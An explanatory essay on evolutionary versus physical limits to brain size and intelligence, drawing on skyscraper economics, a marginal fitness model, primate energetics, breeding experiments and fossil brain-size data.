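# Fitness-optimal brain size and the physical maximum of intelligence

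## What are the two claims, and what kind of limit does each describe?

About 2.5 million years ago, the brains of human ancestors were about the size of a chimpanzee's (Hofman, 2014, *Evolution of the human brain*). The human brain has tripled in volume since then. There are two common explanations of why it stopped growing and why people are not more intelligent. The evolutionary claim is that natural selection stopped enlarging the brain when further growth would have harmed survival and reproduction more than it helped. The physical claim is that the laws of physics rule out any brain much more intelligent than a human one.

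If only the evolutionary claim is true, smarter brains are possible but would not have improved the fitness of the animals that had them. If the physical claim is true, nobody could ever grow or build a smarter brain. Writers often conflate the two. According to the subtitle of *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 Scientific American article by Douglas Fox, the laws of physics will probably end the growth of human brainpower. Yet Simon Laughlin, the Cambridge neuroscientist whose work supplies much of the article's physics, told Fox he doubted that brains face a hard limit like the speed of light. He expected diminishing returns, which concern whether more intelligence is worth the resources it requires.

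### The height that pays and the height that stands

In 1930 the economist W. C. Clark and the architect J. L. Kingston calculated how tall an office tower across the street from Grand Central Station in New York should be to earn the best return. They arrived at 63 storeys (Barr, 2018). Each extra floor brings in rent, but it also needs heavier foundations, more wind bracing and (the biggest expense) more lift shafts, which take up space on the floors below. At some height the rent from one more floor only just covers the cost of adding it, and a developer who wants to make money stops there.

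A 64th storey would have come nowhere near bringing the tower down. In *Why skyscrapers are so short*, published in Works in Progress, Brian Potter cites an engineering estimate that a steel frame could reach perhaps 10,000 feet (3,000 metres) if it only had to resist gravity, and about half that if it also had to resist sideways forces such as wind. The most profitable height, 63 storeys, is roughly 250 metres, or about a sixth of that lower limit.

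The most profitable height and the greatest height at which a building can stand also change for different reasons. Clark and Kingston assumed land at $200 a square foot, according to the Skyscraper Museum's *Economic Height*. If land is more expensive, it is worth stacking more floors on the same plot, so the most profitable height rises even though the steel is no stronger. The structural limit rose when builders replaced load-bearing masonry walls with steel skeletons, which removed the need for very thick walls at the base. The 16-storey Monadnock Building, one of the last skyscrapers to rest on masonry walls, needed walls six feet thick at the base, and taller masonry buildings needed even thicker ones.

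Animal body size shows a similar gap. A four-legged animal could weigh about 109 tonnes if leg strength were the only constraint, according to an estimate in Science News Explores' *Monstrous mammals would break the body rules*. Male African bush elephants, the largest land mammals alive, average about six tonnes.

### Fitness and selection

Members of a species differ from one another, and parents pass some of these differences on to their offspring. Natural selection is the process by which inherited differences that help organisms leave more offspring tend to become more common over the generations. Fitness is an organism's expected contribution to later generations through survival and reproduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology treat fitness as a probabilistic disposition, so a very fit organism can still leave no young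 through bad luck. Fitness also depends on the environment, so the same body can do well in one place and badly in another.

Natural selection doesn't reward impressive qualities for their own sake. *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution* tells a fable about a mighty lion who dominates his pride into old age but is sterile. His fitness is zero, while a feeble lion who mates secretly passes on his genes. Intelligence is no exception, so a larger brain raises fitness only if it leads, on balance, to more surviving descendants. More of a useful trait can easily reduce that number. For example, a bird that hatches more chicks than it can feed may lose all of them.

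### The human brain in figures

A neuron is a cell that receives and sends electrical signals. It sends them down its axon, a long fibre whose branching tips contact other cells. The brain's grey matter is mostly cell bodies and local wiring, and its white matter is mostly long-distance axons. Larger primate brains have a higher proportion of white matter. It makes up 9 percent of the brain in the pygmy marmoset, a tiny monkey, and about 35 percent in humans, the highest share that Hofman reports for any primate.

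An average human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres, weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 15 to 25 watts, according to *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*. It makes up about 2 percent of body weight and uses about 20 percent of the energy the body uses at rest.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. This figure is rough, but it is better than the 100 billion given in older sources, including Hofman and Fox, which nobody seems to have measured. It comes from a method that turns brain tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei and counts them. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who developed the method with Roberto Lent, reviews the results in her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). As Goriely (2024) points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, the figure is an average over only four men's brains, which narrows the male average only to between 73 and 99 billion,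 and a later count of five elderly women's brains implies an average between 61 and 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure and stresses how hard it is to do these counts on human brains after death. About 16 billion of the neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language, and most of the others are in the cerebellum at the back of the brain.

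### Four limits

"The limit of intelligence" can mean at least four things, and it helps to put them in rising order, starting with the most restrictive.

The fitness optimum is the brain size at which, in a given environment, the fitness lost by having a slightly larger brain would equal the fitness gained. To establish it, a biologist would need evidence that individuals with somewhat larger brains and individuals with somewhat smaller ones both left fewer descendants in that environment. A species' current brain size is not enough evidence, because selection can lag behind changes in the environment. Gannets normally lay one egg, but when an experimenter gave them a second, they reared both chicks. The ornithologist David Lack suggested that the one-egg habit dated from a time when food was scarcer, which Dawkins, in *Constraints on Perfection*, finds thoroughly plausible.

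A new environment moves the fitness optimum even if neurons themselves don't change, and cooking may have done this for humans. Herculano-Houzel argues that fire let early humans take in a day's energy in much less time, so they could support a number of neurons that a great ape probably could not support on raw food.

The design maximum is the most capable brain that the existing primate plan could yield if reproductive cost did not matter. Anatomists estimate it by measuring how grey matter, white matter and other components grow with brain size across living primates, then extrapolating to larger brains than any that exist. Hofman arrives at about 3,500 cubic centimetres this way, "assuming constant design". A new plan would move the limit, and a comparison with rodents suggests how far. A tenfold increase in neurons makes a rodent brain about 35 times larger, but a primate brain only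 ten or eleven times larger. Herculano-Houzel calculates that a rodent brain of 1.5 kilograms, a little over the human size, would hold about 12 billion neurons, a seventh of the human number. Extrapolating from rodents alone could therefore badly underestimate how many neurons a brain of that size can contain.

Even so, a new plan does not evolve easily. Gilbert (2000), in *Developmental Constraints*, describes how evolutionary history constrains the development of embryos. Adult vertebrates have little use for the notochord, a rod along the back that their distant ancestors relied on, but every vertebrate embryo still has to make one because it directs the formation of the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord. Because evolution modifies existing structures, a design maximum could limit a lineage for a very long time without being a law of physics.

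The neuron maximum is the most capable brain that could be built from neurons under any plan. Curves fitted to living species cannot establish it, because they reflect only the plans those species have. Establishing it takes facts about the cells: how thin an axon can get before random noise swamps its signals, how fast a pulse travels, and how much energy each pulse uses. It also takes an argument that no arrangement of such cells could overcome the limits those facts impose, which is hard to make. Peter Cochrane and two co-authors made a claim of roughly this kind in 1995, that the human brain has almost reached the limit of a neuron-based system. A new type of cell that signalled differently would change the neuron maximum.

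The physical maximum is the most capable thinking system that the laws of physics allow in any material. Researchers could establish it only by deriving it from general laws, such as those governing heat and the speed of light, not by dissecting more animals. The maximum is fixed, although a discovery in physics could change what people believe it to be.

The neuron maximum and the physical maximum are easy to confuse because biologists use the word "physical" for limits that also depend on an animal's biology. Gilbert, for example, lists as a physical constraint that no vertebrate can have wheels, because blood cannot circulate to a rotating organ. This is correct, but the constraint depends on blood as well as physics, so it does not apply to cars. Similarly, a limit that follows from physics and the proteins in a neuron's membrane would not apply to a system without those proteins.

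Take the fitness optimum to stand for the capability of a brain of that size, and the order of the four follows from the definitions:

fitness optimum ≤ design maximum ≤ neuron maximum ≤ physical maximum

The four limits are nested. The brain that selection favours is one of those possible on the primate plan, all of which are among the brains that can be built from neurons, and all of those obey physics. A proof that physics rules out some mental feat would therefore apply to neurons and primates too. But the definitions don't determine the size of the gaps between the limits, any of which could be tiny or enormous, so a proof that selection stopped at 1,350 cubic centimetres would not show how far above the human level the other three limits lie.

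### Capable by what measure?

Intelligence has no standard unit, so "maximal intelligence" has no clear meaning until someone specifies a scale. In *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021) define intelligence as "the capacity to realize complex goals" and point out that how intelligent people look depends on the scale chosen. People look very intelligent compared with other animals, but may rank quite low on a scale that runs from zero to the physical maximum. They see no physical law against systems far more intelligent than a human brain, though they assert this without calculating it.

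Brain size is a poor proxy for intelligence across species. A cow's brain is well over 100 times as large as a mouse's, but Fox says the cow is no smarter. A cow and a chimpanzee both have brains of about 400 grams. Brain size relative to body size is also a poor proxy. Capuchin monkeys have larger brains for their body size than gorillas do, but perform worse on cognitive tests.

Counting neurons works better, but it matters which neurons are counted. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found in *The elephant brain in numbers* that the African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human number. But 97.5 percent of them are in the cerebellum, which leaves about 6 billion in the rest of the brain, compared with some 16 billion in the human cortex alone. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that, across species, intelligence correlates tightly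 only with the number of neurons in the cortex combined with the speed at which they work. Speed alone is not enough, since a pocket calculator does sums millions of times faster than a person but cannot plan a meal.

Brain size, neuron number, processing speed and problem-solving ability are different quantities, and a limit on one is not a limit on another. Similarly, a skyscraper can gain usable space without getting taller. Before fluorescent lighting, office workers had to sit within 30 feet of a window. Afterwards, Works in Progress reports, the usable share of a skyscraper's floor rose from 65 percent to as much as 80. A brain that cannot get any bigger might likewise hold more neurons if they were smaller, or do more with the same neurons if they were better connected. A person can also solve harder problems with the same brain after learning to write things down.

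Anyone who argues for a ceiling therefore has to say which limit they mean and which quantity has reached it. Hofman is fairly clear about both. His limit applies to brains built on the primate plan, and the quantity is the brain's capacity to process information. He treats the complexity of the cortex's circuitry as a measure of intelligence, so his limit is a limit on intelligence only if that assumption is right.

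## Why would selection stop enlarging a brain that could still become more capable?

Clark and Kingston's tower stopped at 63 storeys because the rent from a 64th would not have covered its cost. Selection can stop enlarging brains for a similar reason. A few lines of calculus also show that if selection stopped enlarging a brain because the drawbacks of size were rising, a larger brain would still have been more capable.

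### The marginal argument

Let b stand for brain size and I(b) for the ability that a brain of that size gives its owner on the existing plan. Let C(b) be what the brain costs its owner in survival and reproduction, through extra food, slower growth, riskier births and so on. If each unit of ability adds k units of fitness, the animal's fitness W is

W(b) = kI(b) − C(b)

Selection favours larger brains as long as a little more brain would raise W. It stops at the fitness optimum, b*, where the extra benefit equals the extra cost:

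kI′(b*) = C′(b*)

The prime mark (′) means "the slope of", so I′(b) is the extra ability from one more small unit of brain. The left side of the equation is the marginal benefit and the right side is the marginal cost.

The drawbacks of a brain increase with its size, so the right side is greater than zero. Since the left side equals the right and k is positive, I′(b*) must also be positive. This means ability is still rising with brain size at b*, where selection stops enlarging the brain.

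At the size of greatest ability, the slope of I is zero. An animal with a slightly smaller brain would be almost exactly as capable and would need less food, so it would leave more descendants. An animal with a larger brain would need more food and be less capable. The fitness optimum therefore lies below the size of greatest ability.

This holds for any smooth formula in which fitness rises with ability at a given brain size and falls with brain size at a given ability, not just for the simple subtraction used here. But the argument gives the direction of the gap, not its size.

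### An example with invented numbers

Suppose ability is the square root of brain size in litres, so that a brain four times as large is twice as capable. Suppose each litre costs c units of fitness, and set k at 2.32. These numbers are invented, and k is 2.32 only because that makes the answer come out near the size of a human brain. Then

W(b) = 2.32√b − cb

and setting the slope to zero gives b* = (2.32 / 2c)². With c = 1, the optimum is about 1.35 litres. With c = 0.5, it is about 5.4 litres.

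| Cost per litre (c) | Brain size (litres) | Ability | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 (optimum) | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 2.69 | 1.64 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 5.38 | 2.32 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.16 | 2.02 |
| 0.5 | 5.38 (optimum) | 2.32 | 2.69 |

If richer food, for example, halved the fitness penalty for brain size (c), the optimal brain would be four times as large and twice as able, even though the neurons were no better and the relation between size and ability had not changed. A brain of 5.38 litres, which had a fitness of zero when c was 1, would now be optimal. Doubling k instead would move the optimum just as far, because the optimum depends only on the ratio of k to c.

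A square root also keeps rising forever, so there is no size at which these imaginary brains are most capable. A biologist who saw only the animals with c = 1, whose brains had stopped at 1.35 litres, might wrongly conclude that brains can't get any more capable.

Fitness changes very little near the optimum. With c = 1, a brain of 1.5 litres is 11 percent larger than the fitness-optimal one and about 6 percent more capable, but its owner's fitness is only 0.3 percent lower. If fitness varies with brain size in a similar way in real populations, somewhat more capable individuals could be common in a population at its optimum, and the reduction in fitness from their larger brains would be very hard to detect.

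The fourfold increase comes from assuming that ability rises with the square root of brain size. If ability rose with the logarithm instead, which flattens out faster, halving the fitness lost per unit of brain would only double the best size.

### Where the argument breaks down

The proof assumes that ability changes smoothly with brain size. Ability could instead rise steadily up to, say, 1.4 litres and then collapse, perhaps because signals start arriving too late to be useful. If further growth still increases fitness just below 1.4 litres, selection pushes brain size up to that point, and the fitness optimum is also the size of greatest ability. A sudden collapse in ability is therefore the main way the evolutionary limit and the design limit could coincide.

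Even then, a population would probably settle a little short of the edge. Individuals vary, so if the average is at the edge, about half of them are past it. *Don't Fall Off the Adaptation Cliff* (Vercken, Wellenreuther and colleagues, 2012) models this effect and applies it to litter size in guinea pigs, sexual selection in damselflies and the shape of the human lung. When fitness drops more steeply on one side of its peak than on the other, selection doesn't necessarily favour the value at the peak.

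The argument also assumes that the population has reached its optimum, but a trait can stop changing for other reasons. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* lists three possible reasons why most animals are only moderately good at learning: selection may not favour better learning, the population may lack genetic variation that selection can act on, or better learning may have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. Only the last describes a fitness optimum set by a trade-off between benefits and drawbacks. The equation does not apply to a species whose brain stopped getting larger because the right mutations never occurred.

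Finally, the formula treats ability as a single quantity. With several abilities, each with its own value to fitness, the marginal benefit is a sum:

k₁I₁′(b*) + k₂I₂′(b*) + … = C′(b*)

At the fitness-optimal size, a slightly larger brain must still improve the overall mix of abilities that matter for leaving descendants, but it can make some of those abilities worse. For example, it might plan better but react more slowly. An ability that never mattered for leaving descendants, such as solving differential equations, could be rising, flat or falling at that point.

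### Food

Isler and van Schaik write in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* that the benefits of cleverness may be so widespread among primates that most differences in relative brain size come from how well species can avoid the drawbacks of a larger brain. If so, many species are like the imaginary animals above. They would all benefit from a larger brain, and they differ mainly in c.

The most obvious drawback of a larger brain is that it uses more energy. Herculano-Houzel (2011) argued in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. Each billion neurons uses about 6 kilocalories a day, and a human brain uses 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts. In primates, the number of neurons also rises in proportion to brain volume, so a straight line, as in the invented example, is a reasonable first guess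 for how energy use rises with brain volume.

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, turned this price into hours of feeding. For 11 primate species, from the marmoset to the gorilla, they divided the energy each species needs in a day by the hours it spends eating. The energy gained per hour rose with roughly the square root of body mass. They then set the energy that a primate can gather equal to the energy it needs:

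H × 25.35 × M^0.526 = 70 × M^0.75 + 6N

H is hours of feeding per day, M is body mass in kilograms and N is the number of neurons in billions. The term 70 × M^0.75 is Kleiber's law, a standard estimate of the energy an animal's body uses at rest. The body's needs grow faster with mass than the energy it gathers per hour of feeding, so beyond a certain size a bigger body leaves less energy for neurons.

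According to this formula, a primate that eats raw food for 8 hours a day can support at most 53 billion neurons, and only if it weighs no more than about 24 kilograms. With 10 hours of feeding, the maximum rises to 113 billion neurons, and the weight limit for supporting that many rises to 64 kilograms. A 70-kilogram person with 86 billion neurons would have to eat for about 9.3 hours a day, and each additional 10 billion neurons would take another quarter of an hour. A gorilla whose brain made up 2 percent of its body mass, as a human's does, would need 122 billion more neurons and an extra 2 hours and 12 minutes of feeding. Gorillas already eat for about 8 hours a day on average, and sometimes for nearly 10.

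The formula gives feeding times close to those recorded in the field for baboons, chimpanzees and orangutans. This match is limited support, because the formula was derived largely from the same kind of records. Better support comes from orangutans, which lose weight when food is scarce and have smaller braincases in the forests of Borneo, where food quality is low, than in Sumatra.

The formula also gives the largest number of neurons a primate could feed. The fitness optimum would be lower, because an animal that spent every available hour eating would have no time to look for mates.

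Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel think cooking removed the limit for *Homo erectus*, which had an estimated 62 billion neurons and would have needed to feed on raw food for more than 8 hours a day. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016) disputes this because the intake formula comes from primates that live largely on plants and ignores the meat and fat that early humans may have eaten. The disagreement is only about which change in diet made energy easier to obtain.

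The energy that brains need may also explain some differences in brain size among much smaller animals. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* compared high- and low-elevation rodents in two groups, *Peromyscus* (deer mice and their relatives) and *Otomys* (African vlei rats). In both, the high-elevation animals had smaller brains, as expected if oxygen and fuel are harder to spare there.

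### The expensive-tissue hypothesis

An animal that can't eat more might still support a larger brain by saving energy elsewhere in its body. In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that this happened in human evolution. As *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition* (2024) describes their idea, a better diet let our ancestors manage with a smaller, less specialised gut, and the saved energy went to the brain.

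If brains and guts generally compete for energy, species with large brains should tend to have small guts. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested this in 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates. They controlled for fat-free body mass, because larger animals have larger organs and fat reserves could distort a comparison based on total weight. Brain size did not correlate negatively with the size of the gut or of any other organ that uses a lot of energy. It did correlate negatively with fat stores, according to the summary in *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress*.

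The proposed trade of guts for brains doesn't seem to be a general rule among mammals. Brains still need a lot of energy, however, and National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains* reports other ways of saving it that the researchers considered. These include slower growth and walking on two legs, which uses less energy than knuckle-walking or climbing. It was still unclear whether primates, and humans in particular, were a special case.

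Comparisons between species are also an imprecise way to find trade-offs. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* gives the example of a study that linked brain size to mating system. Accounting for one more variable, the animals' adaptations to their way of foraging, changed the result, and brain size then had no correlation with the mass of the testes, which also use a lot of energy. A species can make several trade-offs at once to support its brain, so the lack of a correlation with any one organ doesn't show that the species made none.

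### Raising young with large brains

A young animal has to fuel its brain before the brain is much use. The brain takes about 87 percent of the energy a human newborn uses at rest, and 44 percent at age five, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. A five-year-old in a foraging group would not gather much food.

van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, call this the bootstrapping problem. The young of large-brained species could not find enough food to build their own brains, so somebody else has to supply the energy, through eggs, the womb, milk or food brought to the young. On this view, a species' brain size depends partly on how much its parents can provide.

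Some birds hatch helpless and rely on their parents for food, while others, such as ducklings, feed themselves almost at once. Species that hatch helpless have larger adult brains for their body size. In a study of 1,176 bird species that van Schaik and colleagues discuss, species that feed their young for longer had larger brains. Once the researchers took this feeding into account, the usual measures of how much thinking a species has to do, such as group size, were barely linked to brain size. That may be because feeding young takes the same abilities as living in groups and is easier to measure, so the result doesn't prove that the demands of growing a brain matter more than its benefits.

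*Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* (Song, Griesser and van Schaik, 2025) extends the comparison to fishes, amphibians and reptiles. Across 1,059 vertebrate species, larger newborns and warmer bodies were each associated with larger adult brains, and their combined effect was greater than the sum of their separate effects. In cold-blooded species that abandon their eggs, newborn size was not associated with adult brain size. Temperature matters partly because cooling reduces the brain's energy use much less than the rest of the body's, so the brain takes up a larger share of a cold animal's energy budget.

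Large brains also slow reproduction. Isler and van Schaik reported in *The Expensive Brain* (2009) that mammals with relatively large brains have fewer young per year than their smaller-brained relatives. Some large-brained carnivores avoid this because other group members help feed the young, and these species can even produce more offspring in less time.

*Slowly but Surely* (2025) found that larger-brained primates start to breed later but that more of their young survive to breeding age. Even so, their populations have a lower maximum growth rate. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile therefore depends partly on circumstances, since a species that often has to recover quickly from disasters may lose more from slow breeding than one whose numbers are stable.

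Isler and van Schaik have estimated a "gray ceiling" for apes at a brain mass of about 700 grams. Above it, a mother without help could not supply enough energy for her young, according to *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (2026). The human brain is twice that size, and human mothers get help from fathers, grandmothers and others. In *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025) argue that shared child care came early and helped to set off the changes that produced large human brains. If they are right, help from others lifted a limit that would have looked absolute from studying apes.

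### Birth

A baby's head must also fit through the mother's pelvis. Labour becomes obstructed in 3 to 6 percent of births worldwide, mostly because the baby's head or shoulders are too big for the pelvis. Without medical care, obstructed labour often kills or badly injures mother and child. It seems odd that selection has not widened the pelvis enough to prevent this.

The traditional explanation is the "obstetrical dilemma", the idea that babies' heads need a wide pelvis but walking upright needs a narrow one. However, *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* notes that pelvic dimensions vary a lot among women, with no obvious effect on the mechanics of how they walk. The review *Humans are not unique* (2026) also shows that difficult birth is common among placental mammals, not just in our large-brained species.

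*Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans* (Mitteroecker, Huttegger and colleagues, 2016) shows that even a weak advantage for large babies or narrow pelvises would be enough to explain why some babies don't fit through the birth canal. Let D be the size of the baby minus the size of the birth canal. Fitness rises slowly with D, because larger newborns survive better and a narrower pelvis better supports the organs above it. Once D passes zero, the baby no longer fits and fitness drops to zero.

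The best outcome for an individual is a baby that only just fits, but D varies from one birth to the next in a roughly symmetrical bell curve, so the best average for a population is some way short of the edge. Moving the average further back would save some mothers and babies, but it would slightly reduce fitness in all the other births by making the babies smaller or the pelvises wider. In the model's main example, fitness rises by 0.1 units for each standard deviation of D. The best average is then 1.7 standard deviations short of the edge, and a population at this optimum still loses the 4.5 percent of births that fall beyond the edge.

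Caesarean sections remove the cliff. The model implies that their regular use has already raised the rate of mismatched births by 10 to 20 percent, so that a rate of, say, 3 percent would become 3.3 to 3.6 percent. The obstetrician Richard Grossman objected in *Are human heads getting larger?* that the paper cited no evidence that newborns' heads had grown. More recent evidence favours the model. According to KLI's *Over the edge* (2026), a notice from the Austrian research institute whose president is Mitteroecker, a study comparing Swiss births from 1896 to 1939 with French births from 2011 to 2013 found the expected shift towards a tighter fit. But diets also changed enormously between those periods, and Mitteroecker and colleagues themselves point out that a woman who grew up on poor food and later eats a richer diet may have a baby too large for her pelvis. A comparison of two countries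 a century apart can't easily separate this effect from evolution.

Fitness drops sharply when a baby's head is too big for the birth canal, but this drop has nothing to do with how well large brains work. Such a baby might have grown up to be brilliant if it had survived. Birth also limits the size of the head only at that moment, and the human brain more than doubles in size afterwards.

### Breeding animals for brains and learning

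Comparisons between species can show that brain size is correlated with certain disadvantages, but species also differ in many other ways. Experimenters can avoid this problem by breeding animals for larger brains or better learning, then observing what else changes.

Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues bred guppies, small freshwater fish, for larger and smaller brains, and published the first results in 2013. They started with three stocks of 75 pairs, descended from wild fish caught in Trinidad. They could not weigh a living guppy's brain, so they let each pair produce at least two broods, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* describes how the team then ranked the pairs in each stock by brain weight relative to body length, bred one line from the offspring of the top quarter and another from the offspring of the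 bottom quarter, and repeated the process in the next generation. This gave three large-brained lines and three small-brained ones.

After only two generations, guppy lines bred for large and small brains differed by 9 percent in relative brain size, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. By the fifth generation, they differed by 15.4 percent in relative brain size and 11.9 percent in number of neurons. Such a fast response means the founding fish already had the genetic variation needed for larger brains, so a shortage of suitable mutations can't explain why wild guppies don't have them.

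The larger brains brought benefits. Large-brained females did better in a test of learning about numbers. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether this showed that larger brains learn better, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended that interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. In a later experiment, large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female more quickly (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014, *A larger brain confers a benefit*). Large-brained fish also survived better alongside predators.

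The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and tended to produce fewer offspring, and the young females grew more slowly during their first ten weeks. These results support the marginal argument, because guppies could evolve larger brains that seem to be more capable, but the fish that have them reproduce less. The smaller guts also fit Aiello and Wheeler's idea, which had failed across mammals. But Aiello said in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies" and wanted to see similar work on mammals such as mice.

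The benefit doesn't appear in every test either. In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, researchers gave 96 female fish from the seventh generation a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching. The large-brained and small-brained fish used the same learning strategies.

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki directly selected fruit flies for learning ability. They offered the flies two fruit-flavoured jellies, one of which contained bitter quinine, and later offered the same flavours without the quinine. Flies that had learned to avoid the previously bitter flavour laid their eggs on the other one, and the experimenters bred from those eggs. The flies got better at learning over the generations. In 2003 Mery and Kawecki reported that the larvae of these flies had become worse at competing for food than larvae from unselected populations, even though the competition gave them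 no opportunity to use their improved learning ability.

Flies bred for better learning had shorter lives, and Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for long life were almost 40 percent worse at learning when young. Quick learning doesn't always help in the wild. In *The quick are the dead*, pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer after their release.

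Not every experiment finds such large disadvantages. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps bred to learn quickly, which lived as long as ordinary wasps and laid as many eggs. The only sign of a disadvantage was that their learning slowly fell back towards its old level once the experimenters stopped selecting for it. A disadvantage that small would still keep the fitness optimum below the point of greatest ability, but perhaps only slightly.

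## Is the human brain actually at a fitness optimum?

Breeding experiments with guppies and fruit flies show that a larger brain or better learning can reduce reproduction. The evidence that selection stopped enlarging the human brain at its fitness optimum is less direct, because nobody has bred humans for brain size or can check whether people with larger heads 100,000 years ago had fewer children than their neighbours. The claim also assumes both that human brains stopped getting larger and that the increasing disadvantages of size stopped them, and either assumption could be false.

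### When did brains stop growing?

The braincase fits closely around the brain, so fossil skulls give a fairly good record of brain size. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) merged 14 earlier studies into a series of 233 fossils covering the past 3.2 million years. Because the dates are uncertain, it averaged the volumes in blocks of 100,000 years. Brain size hardly changed until 2.0 million years ago, then rose until 1.5 million years ago. It stayed roughly level until about 700,000 years ago, then rose again until about 10,000 years ago.

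The second plateau in brain size lasted 800,000 years, much longer than our species has existed. A biologist studying our ancestors near the end of it might have wrongly concluded that their brains had reached a limit.

By Gingerich's dates, brain size kept increasing almost until the start of farming, so there is no long plateau to explain. But his method could easily miss a short one, because it needs at least five time blocks containing fossils, or about 500,000 years, to distinguish a plateau from random change.

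Jeffrey Stibel's *Did increasing brain size place early humans at risk of extinction?* (2025) puts the end of brain growth earlier. He compared about 800 skulls, 690 of them from *Homo sapiens*. *Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that growth slowed after about 300,000 years ago and brain size peaked about 100,000 years ago. But *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* found that relative brain size rose over time within each species, and faster in later species, including our own. Researchers therefore disagree even about whether brains stopped growing during the history of *Homo sapiens*.

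Stibel attributes the plateau to stabilising selection, which works against unusually large and unusually small brains and so keeps the average near an optimum. He also found that over the past 100,000 years brains were larger in cold periods than in warm ones. He thinks this is because a warm climate makes a large brain harder to fuel and cool. If he is right, the optimum has moved several times within the history of our species.

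Stibel also suggests that large brains put some human populations at greater risk of extinction, while others survived by shifting mental work to tools, language and shared knowledge. Evidence from other mammals is mixed. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* found that species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to survive. A team studying living mammals found the opposite. One member, Gonzalez Suarez, told Inside Science that "large brains are bad news" for mammals in general, though humans are probably an exception.

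Extinction is a poor guide to the fitness optimum. If a larger brain helps an individual leave more descendants than its neighbours, selection among individuals will favour it, even if larger brains make the whole population slower to recover from disasters.

### Have brains shrunk since?

In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued that human brains shrank only about 3,000 years ago. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the same dataset of nearly 1,000 specimens in 2022 and found no reduction. Villmoare told UNLV, his university, that human brain size had not changed in 30,000 years, "and probably not in 300,000 years". DeSilva's team replied that researchers had been documenting a reduction in brain size in populations around the world for nearly 90 years, and that the open question was when it happened.

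*Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the claimed reduction in human brain size at about 10 percent, or 100 to 150 millilitres, over the past 10,000 years. That is about one standard deviation, so an average brain today would be smaller than those of roughly 84 percent of people before the decline. Bodies also became smaller, but according to *Shrunken Social Brains?* this accounts for only part of the change.

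If Villmoare and Grabowski are right, brain size has been level for a long time, as it would be at a stable optimum. If the decline is real, the optimum may have fallen, or brains may have grown past it earlier. The decline might also have a cause other than selection. For example, worse food in childhood could produce smaller brains without any genetic change.

Even if there was no decline, the average brain today may not be at today's optimum, because selection close to an optimum is weak. With the fitness curve from the invented example, a population whose brains were 11 percent too large (about one standard deviation) would need about 220 generations, or 5,600 years, to close half the gap if half of the variation in brain size were genetic. Modern medicine and food supplies have changed the disadvantages of a large brain much faster than that.

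### Selection or chance?

Chance as well as selection affects which individuals leave offspring, so average brain size can drift. Whether the average stays level or rises, that doesn't prove selection was the cause.

In *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, the palaeoanthropologists Hubbe and Harvati (2026) tested whether chance could account for the changes in human skulls. They recorded the positions of landmarks on 63 fossil skulls and 24 recent ones and sorted the skulls into eight groups by species and age. They arranged the groups into two lines of descent, one leading to *Homo sapiens* and the other to the Neanderthals, and compared six statistical models of how each line changed.

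Under gradual directional selection, a trait tends to change in the same direction at every step. In a random walk, it is as likely to decrease as to increase at each step. In the stasis model, the trait varies around one fixed value, which Hubbe and Harvati interpret as stabilising selection. Strict stasis allows no variation around that value except sampling noise. In the remaining two models, a trait either moves towards an optimum or jumps once between level periods. Neither had measurable support in the main analysis.

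The table gives each model's Akaike weight, a measure of relative support that penalises models with more adjustable parameters. The weights in each row add up to about 1. "Shape" means the main way the braincases differ, which is largely in how tall and broad they are for their size.

| Braincase trait | Directional selection | Random walk | Stasis | Strict stasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, line to *Homo sapiens* | 0.001 | 0.163 | 0.835 | 0 |
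| Shape, line to *Homo sapiens* | 0.036 | 0.961 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Size, line to Neanderthals | 0 | 0.064 | 0.053 | 0.883 |
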